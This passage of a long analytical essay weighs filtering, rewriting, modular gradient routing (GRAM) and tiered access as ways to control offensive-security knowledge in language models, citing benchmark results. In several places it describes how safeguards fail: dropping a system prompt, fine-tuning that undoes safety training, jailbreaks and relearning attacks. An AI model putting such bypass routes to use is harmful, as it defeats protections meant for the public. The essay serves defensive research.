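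Cisco later built two models on this one. The first was a chat version for practitioners and students. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) reports that it beat both Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini at classifying security flaws. The second, Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, came out in January 2026 and writes out its reasoning before it answers. Yang and colleagues compared it with 18 other models, including OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.

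| Test | Llama 3.1-8B, chat version | Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the class of a flaw | 53.1% | 75.3% | 72.8% |
| The same task with recent flaws | 47.3% | 70.4% | 70.1% |
| Threat-intelligence questions | 60.7% | 69.1% | 81.9% |
| Broad security questions (SecBench) | 74.9% | 72.5% | 88.8% |

The result for recent flaws is the most informative because Cisco's corpus contained CVE records, so a high score on older flaws could partly reflect memory. Yang and colleagues built the newer test from 2025 CVE records and recent notices on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model kept its lead over Llama. However, the 2026 model had also gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the security corpus. On general tests, the model scored slightly below Llama on MMLU (68.3% against 69.8%) and on writing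 short programs (79.9% against 82.3%), but did far better on a test of which answers people would prefer.

GPT-5 did better on eight of the ten security tests, so a model can know a great deal about security without specialising in it. Filtering a large general model could therefore hurt defenders more than not having a small specialist model.

These results support keeping descriptions of flaws and attackers' methods, but they provide much less support for keeping working exploits. Naming the class of a flaw doesn't require the model to attack anything, and the team never trained a second model on the same corpus with the exploit code removed. Defenders may still need such code, but these tests don't measure any work that uses it.

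### What attackers can get elsewhere

The defender's argument also depends on attackers being able to switch easily from a filtered model to another. Unfiltered alternatives exist. Kassianik and colleagues tested one, WhiteRabbitNeo-V2, a pair of open models based on Llama 3.1 that their makers tuned for offensive security and left "uncensored". The smaller model scored 63.1% at naming the class of a flaw, against 63.0% for the Llama model it was built on, and the larger one scored 71.1% against 70.9%. These results suggest that the tuning added little knowledge of flaws, but the test did not measure the models' skill at attacking.

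But publishing a text doesn't give everyone equal access to skilled help. Somebody who has read the SQL chapter still has to find a website with the flaw, adapt the sample input to it, and work out what went wrong when the first attempt fails. A capable model can do much of that work for a person who couldn't do it alone. If a company filtered its model, a beginner might lose a lot of help, while the attackers Kassianik and colleagues describe would lose little because they have the resources to train their own models.

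How much the beginner loses depends on how much better the model would have been without filtering than the best unfiltered alternative. If a free model is nearly as good, the beginner can switch to it, and filtering mainly harms defenders whose employers allow only approved products. If the model would have been far more capable than anything else available, removing the knowledge denies attackers help they couldn't easily replace.

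Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, a security model that anyone can download, was much safer when it was given a system prompt, a standing instruction from whoever runs the model. Yang and colleagues tested it on the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, which cover malware along with subjects such as fraud and hate speech. With the system prompt, it handled 93% of them safely, and adding a separate program to screen requests and answers raised this to 98.25%. But anyone who downloads the model can leave the system prompt out. Without it, the model handled 54.25% of the requests safely, compared with 62.75% for Meta's chat version of Llama.

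### Whether a model has to know harm to recognise it

A model that has never read harmful text may fail to recognise it in its own output. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using toxic language rather than security material.

Their explanation starts with how a model stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of concept i, which they call its entanglement, as

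Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. When entanglement is high, pushing the model away from one concept also disturbs another.

Li and colleagues first trained tiny models with four dimensions on artificial sequences containing 12 patterns. Twelve directions can't all be at right angles in four dimensions, so some must be entangled, and the largest entanglement is at least √(8/44), or about 0.43. They made some patterns rarer than the rest and found that the rare ones were highly entangled, but became less so as more examples of them were added. They suspected that toxicity would behave like a rare pattern in a model trained on carefully cleaned text.

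Researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on the same amount of text from C4, a cleaned web corpus. They added different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, so that it made up between 0% and 25% of the training data. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance. Versions with more 4chan text were better at identifying toxic statements. Simple classifiers also detected toxicity slightly more accurately from the internal activity of the version with 25% 4chan text than from that of the version with none.

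The team mainly tested whether they could make the models less toxic after training. One method was a prompt asking for respectful output. Another was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it writes. The table gives average toxicity from 0 to 100 and the loss on ordinary web text, where higher loss means more damage to the model's general ability.

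| Control applied | Clean data: toxicity | Clean data: loss | 10% toxic data: toxicity | 10% toxic data: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 3.23 |

Toxic training data made the model worse without any control but much better with steering, even after allowing for the damage steering caused. Strong steering of the clean model gave a loss of 2.88 and a toxicity of 19.82, while medium steering of the model trained with toxic data gave a similar loss of 2.85 and a toxicity of 8.19. With steering, the benefit peaked at about 10% toxic data.

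Standard later training gave less consistent results. After supervised fine-tuning, the version with 10% toxic data scored 37.62, hardly better than the clean version's 39.27. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, the toxic-data version scored 27.45 and the clean version 38.86. The team also attacked the steered models with automatically generated jailbreaks for 200 harmful requests, which succeeded on 46% of requests for the model trained on clean data and 38.5% for the one trained with toxic data, a difference of only 15 requests.

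However, recognising harm may require much less exposure than producing it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) filtered toxic text out of the Pile, a large public corpus. The strictest filter removed about 9% of the data. It reduced the model's tendency to write toxic text by about 18% but its ability to identify such text by only about 1%. Rathi and Radford's medical experiment also counts against the claim that refusal needs detailed knowledge, because their token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one.

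A model often needs little security knowledge to recognise an attack. A request to steal customer records from somebody else's website is suspicious even if the model can't write the hostile input. A request to check one line of database code is harder to judge, and the model might need to know about SQL injection to see what the line could do. Keeping general descriptions of SQL injection while removing finished exploits might be enough for many such cases, but the experiments on toxic text don't test that.

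Applying Li and colleagues' result to security raises a further problem. Steering can stop a model from writing abuse, but it wouldn't remove knowledge of an exploit. Anyone with a copy of the model can turn the steering off, and then the extra training data makes the model more dangerous than one trained without that data.

### Rewriting harmful text as teaching

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful passages rather than just adding a warning label to them. They hoped to keep the facts while giving the model a better example of how to discuss them.

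They first scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). GPT-4o-mini scored a sample, which the team used to develop and check cheaper methods. For the full corpus, they used a 7-billion-parameter language model and a small classifier, and took the higher of the two scores. This caught more unsafe text but also flagged more harmless text. Some of the models they tried and rejected were badly oversensitive. One gave an article about robotic sunglasses a score of 4 because it mentioned the sun's radiation.

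The treatment of a document depended on its score:

- Llama 3.1-8B rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or conversations that explained why the subject was sensitive. This produced about 100 billion tokens.
- Documents with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses and explains why. The subjects included malware and hacking.
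- The team then turned the refusal dialogues into articles that taught the same moral lesson.
- In unsafe text, the team inserted a special marker at random positions amounting to 5% of the length, so that the model would associate it with harmful content.

The marker is also useful when the model generates text. The program running the model keeps several possible continuations at each step, discards the half most likely to lead to the marker, and continues with the most probable of the rest.

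The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, then gave them all the same instruction and safety training. After this, almost every harmful request failed, whichever data a model was first trained on. Differences appeared after further fine-tuning on harmless school maths problems, which is known to weaken safety training. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

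| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests | Change from the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unscreened web text | 38.8% | |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Markers added and used during generation | 8.4% | −11.6 |

Maini and colleagues say the moral lessons brought the largest gain, but these figures show a smaller drop for that step than for any other addition. The order also matters, since a later step has fewer failures left to prevent. Rewriting alone lowered compliance by only 5.2 points compared with unscreened text. Most of the improvement came from the refusals, the lessons and the markers.

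The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% suggests that removing harmful text can backfire. But the filter kept only text with a score of 0, which excludes mild swearing and casual financial advice as well as instructions for crimes. The result is therefore weak evidence about a filter that removes only exploits.

Some of the same researchers later studied when to introduce the rewritten text, refusals and markers. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced this material at the start of training, after 20%, after 60%, or never, and trained the models on safe text alone until then. With ordinary generation, the models that never received the material were the least safe straight after pretraining, and those that received it after 20% or 60% were the safest. When the markers were used to choose the output, an early start worked best.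 The timing also changed how much of the material each model saw, which makes the effect of timing harder to isolate. Sam and colleagues reply that seeing more of it didn't consistently make a model safer.

Evidence that rewriting preserves knowledge is weaker. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, Maini and colleagues' model scored 35.2% with unscreened text, 34.6% with safe text alone and 33.0% after they added rewritten text. In the later study, models trained with all the additions from the start scored 12.7%, compared with 6.0% for those trained only on safe text. The studies disagree about factual recall, and neither tests security knowledge separately.

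The SQL chapter would probably lose its most useful details in this process. The scoring rules give a 5 to text that teaches illegal or harmful actions. If the chapter received that score, a refusal dialogue would replace it, sample attack included. With a lower score, it would go to a model instructed to write for schoolchildren and make every sentence safe when read alone, which a line of hostile input can't be. Rewriting could therefore remove detailed attack material much as a filter would.

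If the rewriting preserved the details, the model could still use them, even if its tone was safe. The fine-tuning in both studies used harmless maths problems, a milder test than the adversarial fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance*. An attacker who fine-tuned one of these models on security text would start with whatever knowledge the rewriting kept.

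## The case for keeping it in a separable part of the model

Removing offensive-security text makes a model less useful to defenders, but keeping it means relying on safeguards that somebody may get past. A developer could avoid this choice by training two models, one on all the data for approved security teams and one on filtered data for everybody else. But large models are very expensive to train, and each extra version adds to the cost. A developer who also wanted to control access to virology and nuclear physics separately would need eight models to cover every combination.

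In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe a way to get all of these versions from one training run. Most of the team work at AE Studio, and they collaborated with Anthropic. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives each sensitive subject its own small group of weights. The developer can switch a group on for approved users and off for everyone else.

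### Gradient routing

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights using the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the loss. Training on a page about SQL injection therefore changes weights throughout the model, which makes it hard to find and delete what the model learned from that page.

Gradient routing controls which weights a passage can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. Without the details of the optimiser, the rule for each weight is

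θₖ ← θₖ − η mₖ(x) ∂L/∂θₖ

where θₖ is the weight, η the learning rate, ∂L/∂θₖ the weight's entry in the gradient, and mₖ(x) a mask that depends on the passage x. With a mask of 1, the weight learns normally. With a mask of 0, it stays as it was, although it can still help to predict the passage. (Cloud and colleagues apply their masks to the signals that pass back between neurons, so this is a simplified version.) If security text can change only one group of weights, deleting that group should remove what the model learned from the text.

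Cloud and colleagues also found that a region can learn more than the text routed to it. They trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed the updates for a single token, "California", to one dimension of the model's internal activity. After training, that dimension was closely associated with "Oregon", "Sacramento" and other tokens that they hadn't routed. They call this absorption. They argue that a region that has become good at a subject also helps to predict related unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the rest of the model to learn from.

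In a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, the team routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "vaccine", to a small set of neurons and then deleted those neurons. The deletion damaged the whole model, raising loss more on ordinary web text than on virology papers. The team repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, then tried to restore its knowledge of virology by training it on two papers. Loss on virology stayed 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. The method had partly separated virology from other subjects, but a developer would want a model that still works after the deletion without needing repair.

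### How GRAM works

A language model of the usual kind consists of a stack of layers, and each layer contains a large block of neurons called an MLP. GRAM adds several much smaller MLPs beside it, one for each sensitive subject. The small MLPs for one subject, taken across all the layers, make up that subject's module. Everything else in the model is the core, which is always on. For an input h, the output of the enlarged block is

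E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

where E₁ is the core's MLP, the other Es are the modules' MLPs, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

During training, a label on each batch of text determines which parts of the model are active and which are updated. The probabilities below come from the team's main experiment.

1. When the batch is general text, the core makes the predictions and learns from them. One time in five, a randomly chosen module joins in and learns too, so that the core gets used to working with or without modules.
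2. When the batch is security text, the core and the security module make the predictions together. The security module always learns from the batch, while the core learns from it only half the time. The other modules are off and don't change.
3. After training, the developer chooses which modules to run for each group of users. No further training is needed, and a developer who publishes the weights can delete a module first.

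Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simplified account, in which the general weights are frozen whenever the model trains on sensitive text. The actual setting is a compromise between always freezing those weights and never freezing them. Always freezing them on security text keeps more of the subject in the module, but the model as a whole learns it less well. Updating them every time gives approved users a better model, but switching off the module then removes less.

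### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure performance against a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the text. They take the loss of the model they are testing and find the point in the baseline's training at which the baseline had the same loss. The compute ratio is how far through its training the baseline was at that point:

CR(M, D) = s(loss of M on D) / s(final loss of the baseline on D)

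Here M is the model, D is a set of test documents on one subject, and s(ℓ) is the number of training steps the baseline needed to reach loss ℓ on those documents. The team read s from a curve, L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), fitted to about 100 measurements during the baseline's training.

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 2.5 on security papers. A GRAM model with its security module off has a loss of 2.8, which the baseline reached at step 6,000, so the compute ratio is 6,000/10,000, or 0.6. The ratio should be close to or above 1 for a subject the developer wants to keep, and low for a removed subject.

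It won't fall to 0, because a model trained on nothing about a subject can still use what it learned about the language from other text. The team's first experiment shows how large this effect can be. They trained models with 26 million parameters on two million artificial children's stories sorted into 48 topics, and made four of the topics removable. They compared GRAM with filtering, LoRA and MaxEnt. LoRA trains a small add-on for each topic after the main model is finished and frozen. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that pushes a finished model towards random guesses on the removed topic.

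| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA add-ons | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models scored 0.78 on topics missing from their training data, so GRAM's 0.77 is about as low as one could expect. The effect of turning a module off is easier to see in the model's writing. One story prompt began with a boy hearing a strange whirring outside his home. The GRAM model continued it with a small, glowing alien when its alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

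### Cybersecurity as a removable subject

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four removable subjects: cybersecurity, virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The general text was about 16 billion tokens, with 13.4 billion from educational web pages, 2.4 billion from code in other languages and 160 million from research papers on other subjects. Each removable subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. For cybersecurity, these came from papers in the security and cryptography, networking, and operating systems categories of arXiv, a public research archive. Including general papers in the core was sensible, because otherwise the security module might have scored well just by learning what a research paper looks like.

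Each module had 49.2 million parameters. The team tested five versions of the GRAM model, one with every module off and four with a single module on, and trained a matching filtered model for each. GRAM's results were close to those of the filtered models on general text and on both kept and removed subjects, with a fifth of the training computation. For example, with its virology module on, the model had a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology.

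The team then fine-tuned the models on the removed subjects, using 512 passages, or about half a million tokens, for each. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. But the attack was small. Half a million tokens is little more than 1% of the security text in the training data, and *Deep Ignorance* tested its models against 305 million.

LoRA did about as well as GRAM in this comparison. That weakens the case for GRAM in particular, because a developer could train a filtered model in the ordinary way and add the security knowledge afterwards with LoRA. Roland and colleagues point out that the experiment suited LoRA, which may not have the capacity to learn from a much larger body of text. GRAM did better than LoRA when the team combined all four modules. Its virology score held steady, whereas LoRA got worse on every subject when its add-ons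 were combined. The experiments covered only some of the 16 possible combinations of modules.

### Missing labels

GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when the team hid half of the labels in a test on models with 400 million parameters. A filter can't remove an unlabelled document, so the filtered model learned from the unlabelled security papers as if they were general text. The GRAM model trained on unlabelled text with every module on, and all of its weights could learn from it. After the team switched the modules off, GRAM's average compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM scored slightly lower than the filtered model on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99.

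Roland and colleagues think absorption explains the result, though they haven't tested this directly. On their account, once labelled papers have made the security module good at security, much of what the model learns from unlabelled papers ends up there too. They also hid the labels at random, while a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document. It might miss an exploit that looks like ordinary code, and the same exploit might activate the security module only weakly, so the core would learn from it. The team scored these models only with all the modules off, so the test doesn't show how good at security the model would have been for approved users.

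Work on a related method suggests that separation may have a drawback for approved users. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced Selective Gradient Masking, which reserves a few neurons and attention heads (the parts of a layer that relate words to one another) for the sensitive subject. Text labelled as sensitive can change only the reserved weights. For some of the ordinary text, the method switches these weights off so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text with an uncertain label trains the whole model.

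Shilov and colleagues tested how well this method tolerates labelling errors by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 tokens of it. They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the lost performance, about as many as for a strictly filtered model and seven times as many as for a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method. Neither experiment used security text.

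In the Wikipedia experiment, the complete model was poor at biology even before the team deleted the reserved weights, doing only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation. A looser setup raised this figure to 70%, but deleting the reserved weights then removed slightly less biology knowledge than filtering did. A developer who wants the complete model mainly for defenders would have to test the model both before and after deletion, because a method can remove knowledge very well and still give approved users a weak assistant.

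### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data in proportion. In these runs they kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size. As the models grew, the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell and fine-tuning restored less. Their explanation is that a small model mostly learns general language, which it can pick up from any text, while a large one also learns the details of a subject, which it can't get from other text.

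This is encouraging for developers of much larger models, but the compute ratio is a relative measure, and the larger models were still better in absolute terms at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The attack also used half a million tokens per subject at every model size. That was about a fifth of the original text on the subject for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest, so some of the extra resistance comes from a relatively weaker attack. The team trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, which the team attributed to a change in how they combined updates from different batches.

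### Why research papers are a weak substitute for exploits

A research paper on security mostly explains an idea to other researchers. Many papers in the categories the team used are about encryption, network performance or operating system design, and have little to do with breaking into systems. One sentence the team used to illustrate the security module's effect defines the success rate of attacks that make a machine-learning model misclassify its inputs. Without the module, the model was worse at predicting words such as "attack" and "misclassify". A model could lose the ability to predict these words and still write the hostile input in the SQL chapter.

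Exploit code is harder to separate because most of it is ordinary programming, such as opening connections, building strings and reading files. Only a few lines may depend on a particular flaw. The core in GRAM's main experiment learned from 2.4 billion tokens of public code. If that code included exploits or testing tools, switching off the security module wouldn't have removed what the core learned from them. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no method can separate a dangerous skill from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

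The experiments also measured only how well the models predicted text. They didn't test whether the models could find a vulnerability or solve a capture-the-flag exercise, and models this small would probably have failed even with every module on. The team doesn't yet know whether fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would preserve the separation. Practice tasks such as triggering bugs could teach the core what the module was supposed to contain, unless the developer routed those updates to the module as well.

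### Tiered access today

Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. One critic of gradient routing argued that earlier modular training was never widely adopted because a model performs better when all its parts can share what they learn. GRAM does only slightly worse on general text, which is some evidence against this, but even a small drop could matter to a company competing to have the best model. Roland and colleagues also expect the method to add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

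Companies currently use tiered access, where different users get different models or safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that the leading developers are converging on selective access to their most capable models for security work, giving them a say in which defenders get the best tools. Separable modules wouldn't change that, because someone would still have to decide whom to approve.

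Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 show how one model can serve two groups. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 but made Mythos 5 available only to selected organisations. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic's new model is Mythos on a leash*, Anthropic called Fable 5 the "same underlying model" as Mythos. Unlike Mythos 5, Fable 5 has safeguards that pass requests on cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that these safeguards also catch some harmless requests.

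Opus 4.8 has considerable offensive-security knowledge. CyberScoop reports that, with its safeguards off, it could reproduce nearly 80% of a set of known vulnerabilities in real software from a general description of each. With the safeguards on, the figure was 1%. The weights were the same in both tests, so only the safeguards kept the model from using what it knew.

Anthropic has since widened access in stages. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published in August, sets out several routes:

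- Business customers on the Claude Enterprise plan can have Mythos 5 scan code they own. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't give the model instructions, and a person has to approve each repair.
- Security companies can build Mythos 5 into their products under similar limits.
- Organisations that pass the Cyber Verification Program meet fewer blocks on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models when they work on systems they are authorised to protect. Anthropic planned to add access to Mythos.
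- Project Glasswing gives Mythos to organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements.

The next versions seem to follow the same pattern. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu, a blogger who applied to the verification programme, describes Mythos 5.1 as identical to Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards for vetted people and organisations. OpenAI has a comparable arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced requests about attacks, and OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it would expand access and offer less restrictive safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

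In all of these arrangements, the knowledge stays in the weights. Someone who jailbreaks Fable 5 could reach the abilities of Mythos 5, but a jailbreak can't switch on a module that the company isn't running. Modules would give no extra protection against a thief who copied all the weights, or against a dishonest approved user. As with filtering, the model could also still learn from its prompt. A reader of the post by Roland and colleagues asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could work out missing knowledge for themselves. One reply was that a company running a private model could watch for users who supply the missing material, and that making the model learn a subject from scratch would at least require an attacker to use more computation.

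Tiered access does have an advantage for security work, because it can separate uses of the same knowledge. Mythos 5 needs knowledge of how an attack works to find a flaw and suggest a repair, but the scanning tool reports only the flaw and the repair. A user whose security module was off would lose help with finding flaws and with repairing them. A company could combine the two methods by running the module inside the scanning tool and leaving it off in ordinary conversations.

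## Whether offensive skill can be removed while programming skill stays

A developer can remove or confine offensive-security knowledge only if it can separate that knowledge from ordinary programming skill. This is harder than separating out virology, because finding a weakness in a program mostly takes skills that developers want their models to have: reading code, working out what it does with unusual input, testing the guess, and trying something else when the guess is wrong.

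A programmer reviewing a colleague's search page before it goes online traces the visitor's text through the program, sees that it ends up inside a database command, and asks what an apostrophe would do there. An attacker reading the same code would follow the same steps, but would then write a hostile input instead of repairing the line. A model trained without the SQL chapter might still detect the flaw if it had learned how data moves through a program and how SQL uses punctuation.

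Persistence also helps a model find vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that Claude looked for a flaw in GhostScript, a program that processes PostScript and PDF files, by fuzzing it and then reading through the code. Neither turned up anything significant, but Claude kept going and eventually found a vulnerability. Filtering out security text wouldn't remove the habit of trying another approach. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, considers the ability to attack systems increasingly a by-product of progress in programming and in working independently.

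Missing facts are also easier to replace in security than in biology. A model with tools can look up a CVE record and test an idea on a copy of the program in seconds, while testing an idea in biology requires a laboratory. Comparing a software update with the previous version also shows which lines the developer changed.

One weakness of this argument from entangled skills is that two skills can overlap without being the same. Ordinary programmers, for example, rarely need to know how to bypass a browser's built-in protections. Offensive skill also has at least three parts (knowing facts, finding flaws and building exploits), and removing data might affect each differently.

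### Facts about security

Facts are the easiest part of offensive skill to remove. CVE records, tool names and attackers' usual methods appear in documents that a filter can recognise, and a model is unlikely to guess them. The cyber part of the WMDP benchmark mainly tests this kind of knowledge. It has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about the stages of an attack, from gathering information on a target to what an intruder does once inside.

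"The WMDP Benchmark" (2024) used its cybersecurity questions to test the unlearning method RMU on Zephyr-7B, an open model. The model's score on those questions fell from 44.0% to 28.2%, close to chance, while its average MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Within MMLU, the model kept its general computer science knowledge but lost much of its introductory computer security knowledge, which a defender would want.

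The removal wasn't durable either. Rathi and Radford in medicine, and Shilov and colleagues in biology, later found RMU much easier to undo than the best filtering. A low score on WMDP also doesn't show that a model can't attack anything. A model may no longer be able to name a tool but still be able to spot a mistake in code it is given.

Two tests of Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that describing a software flaw to a model can help it considerably. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* compares its results with those of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had released only to a limited group. On CyberGym, which describes a known flaw and asks the model to trigger it, Opus 4.8 came within five points of Mythos Preview. On another test, which gives no hint about the flaw, Opus 4.8 made some progress on 38.5% of its targets and Mythos Preview on 76.7%.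 The tests use different targets and scoring, so the comparison is loose, but the smaller gap on CyberGym is what we would expect if the description helped the weaker model a lot. A filter that removed such descriptions from training data would therefore do little against a user who could find them and paste them into a prompt.

### Finding flaws and building exploits

Removing security text would probably make a model somewhat worse at finding flaws, because textbooks and catalogues such as MITRE's describe where to look. But much of the same information is in ordinary programming material. Programmers report crashes, discuss the causes and publish fixes, often without mentioning attackers. A report that a program reads past the end of a list when a file is empty may describe a serious vulnerability, but a security filter could easily miss it because it looks like routine maintenance. Filtering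 out such reports would also remove examples of debugging from the training data.

After finding a flaw, an attacker usually has to build an exploit that makes the program do something specific, such as run the attacker's own commands, rather than just crash. ExploitBench, a test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, divides this work into 16 steps, from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code. Its 41 targets are flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. The later steps involve getting past protections, and writing about that is concentrated in security papers, exploit archives and capture-the-flag walkthroughs. If removing data can reduce any part of offensive skill without hurting programming, skill at these later steps is the most likely candidate.

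Even so, a strong model may work out some of the missing material. Seunghyun Lee, one of the researchers behind ExploitBench, reviewed the records of Mythos Preview's attempts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, he found that the model had developed a technique he and a colleague had dismissed as too complex, and had reproduced a vulnerability that, by his account, human researchers had failed to reproduce for more than a year. The flaws in the test are public, so the model may have remembered something about them, though some have no public exploit or bug report. The records can't show whether a model that had never read about exploits would have done the same.

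### Anthropic's models without cyber training

No published experiment has compared large models trained with and without offensive-security text. The closest case is a series of Claude models for which Anthropic held back some training related to attacks.

The series began with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to reduce them more than its other abilities. It also reported a notable improvement over Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering. The announcement didn't explain the method or compare the model with a version trained without it. In independent tests by AISI, Opus 4.7 had an average pass rate of 48.6% on expert-level security tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.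 But Mythos Preview was more capable in general, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%, not far above Opus 4.7, so nobody could tell from these scores alone that Anthropic had tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities.

For the next two models in the series, Anthropic described a simpler policy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company intentionally avoided training Opus 5, released in July, on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8 in May. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, a long report on the model's abilities and risks, attributes whatever offensive skill the model has to general improvement. It compares the two Opus models with Mythos 5 on several tests, all with the safeguards switched off:

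- OSS-Fuzz, an internal test named after the public bug-finding project, has about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model gets no clue about where the flaw is. It scores 0.2 for causing a memory-safety crash, with higher scores for more control over the program, up to 1.0 for taking over the order in which it runs its instructions.
- The Firefox test gives the model 50 groups of crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in version 147 of the browser. The model has to turn one into a working exploit against the browser's JavaScript engine, without some of the protections that a real browser would have. Each model made 250 attempts.
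- In ExploitBench, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the repair for the flaw.
- CyScenarioBench, made by the security company Irregular, consists of simulated attacks with many dependent stages. Anthropic used nine of them.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
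| Firefox: attempts with at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: average steps out of 16, with prompts to continue | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 found flaws in OSS-Fuzz almost exactly as often as Mythos 5 but completed 4 full exploits (about 0.5% of targets), compared with 13 (about 1.6%) for Mythos 5. If each success had been equally likely to come from either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty, so this result alone would be weak evidence of a difference.

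The Firefox test provides much firmer evidence. Among attempts that at least partly succeeded, Mythos 5 turned 221 of 225 (98%) into full exploits, compared with 131 of 218 (60%) for Opus 5 and 22 of 172 (13%) for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also takes the similar rates of partial success for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 as a sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good at identifying vulnerabilities. That reading is generous, because the model is given the crashes at the start, and partial success means choosing a promising one and taking the first steps towards an exploit.

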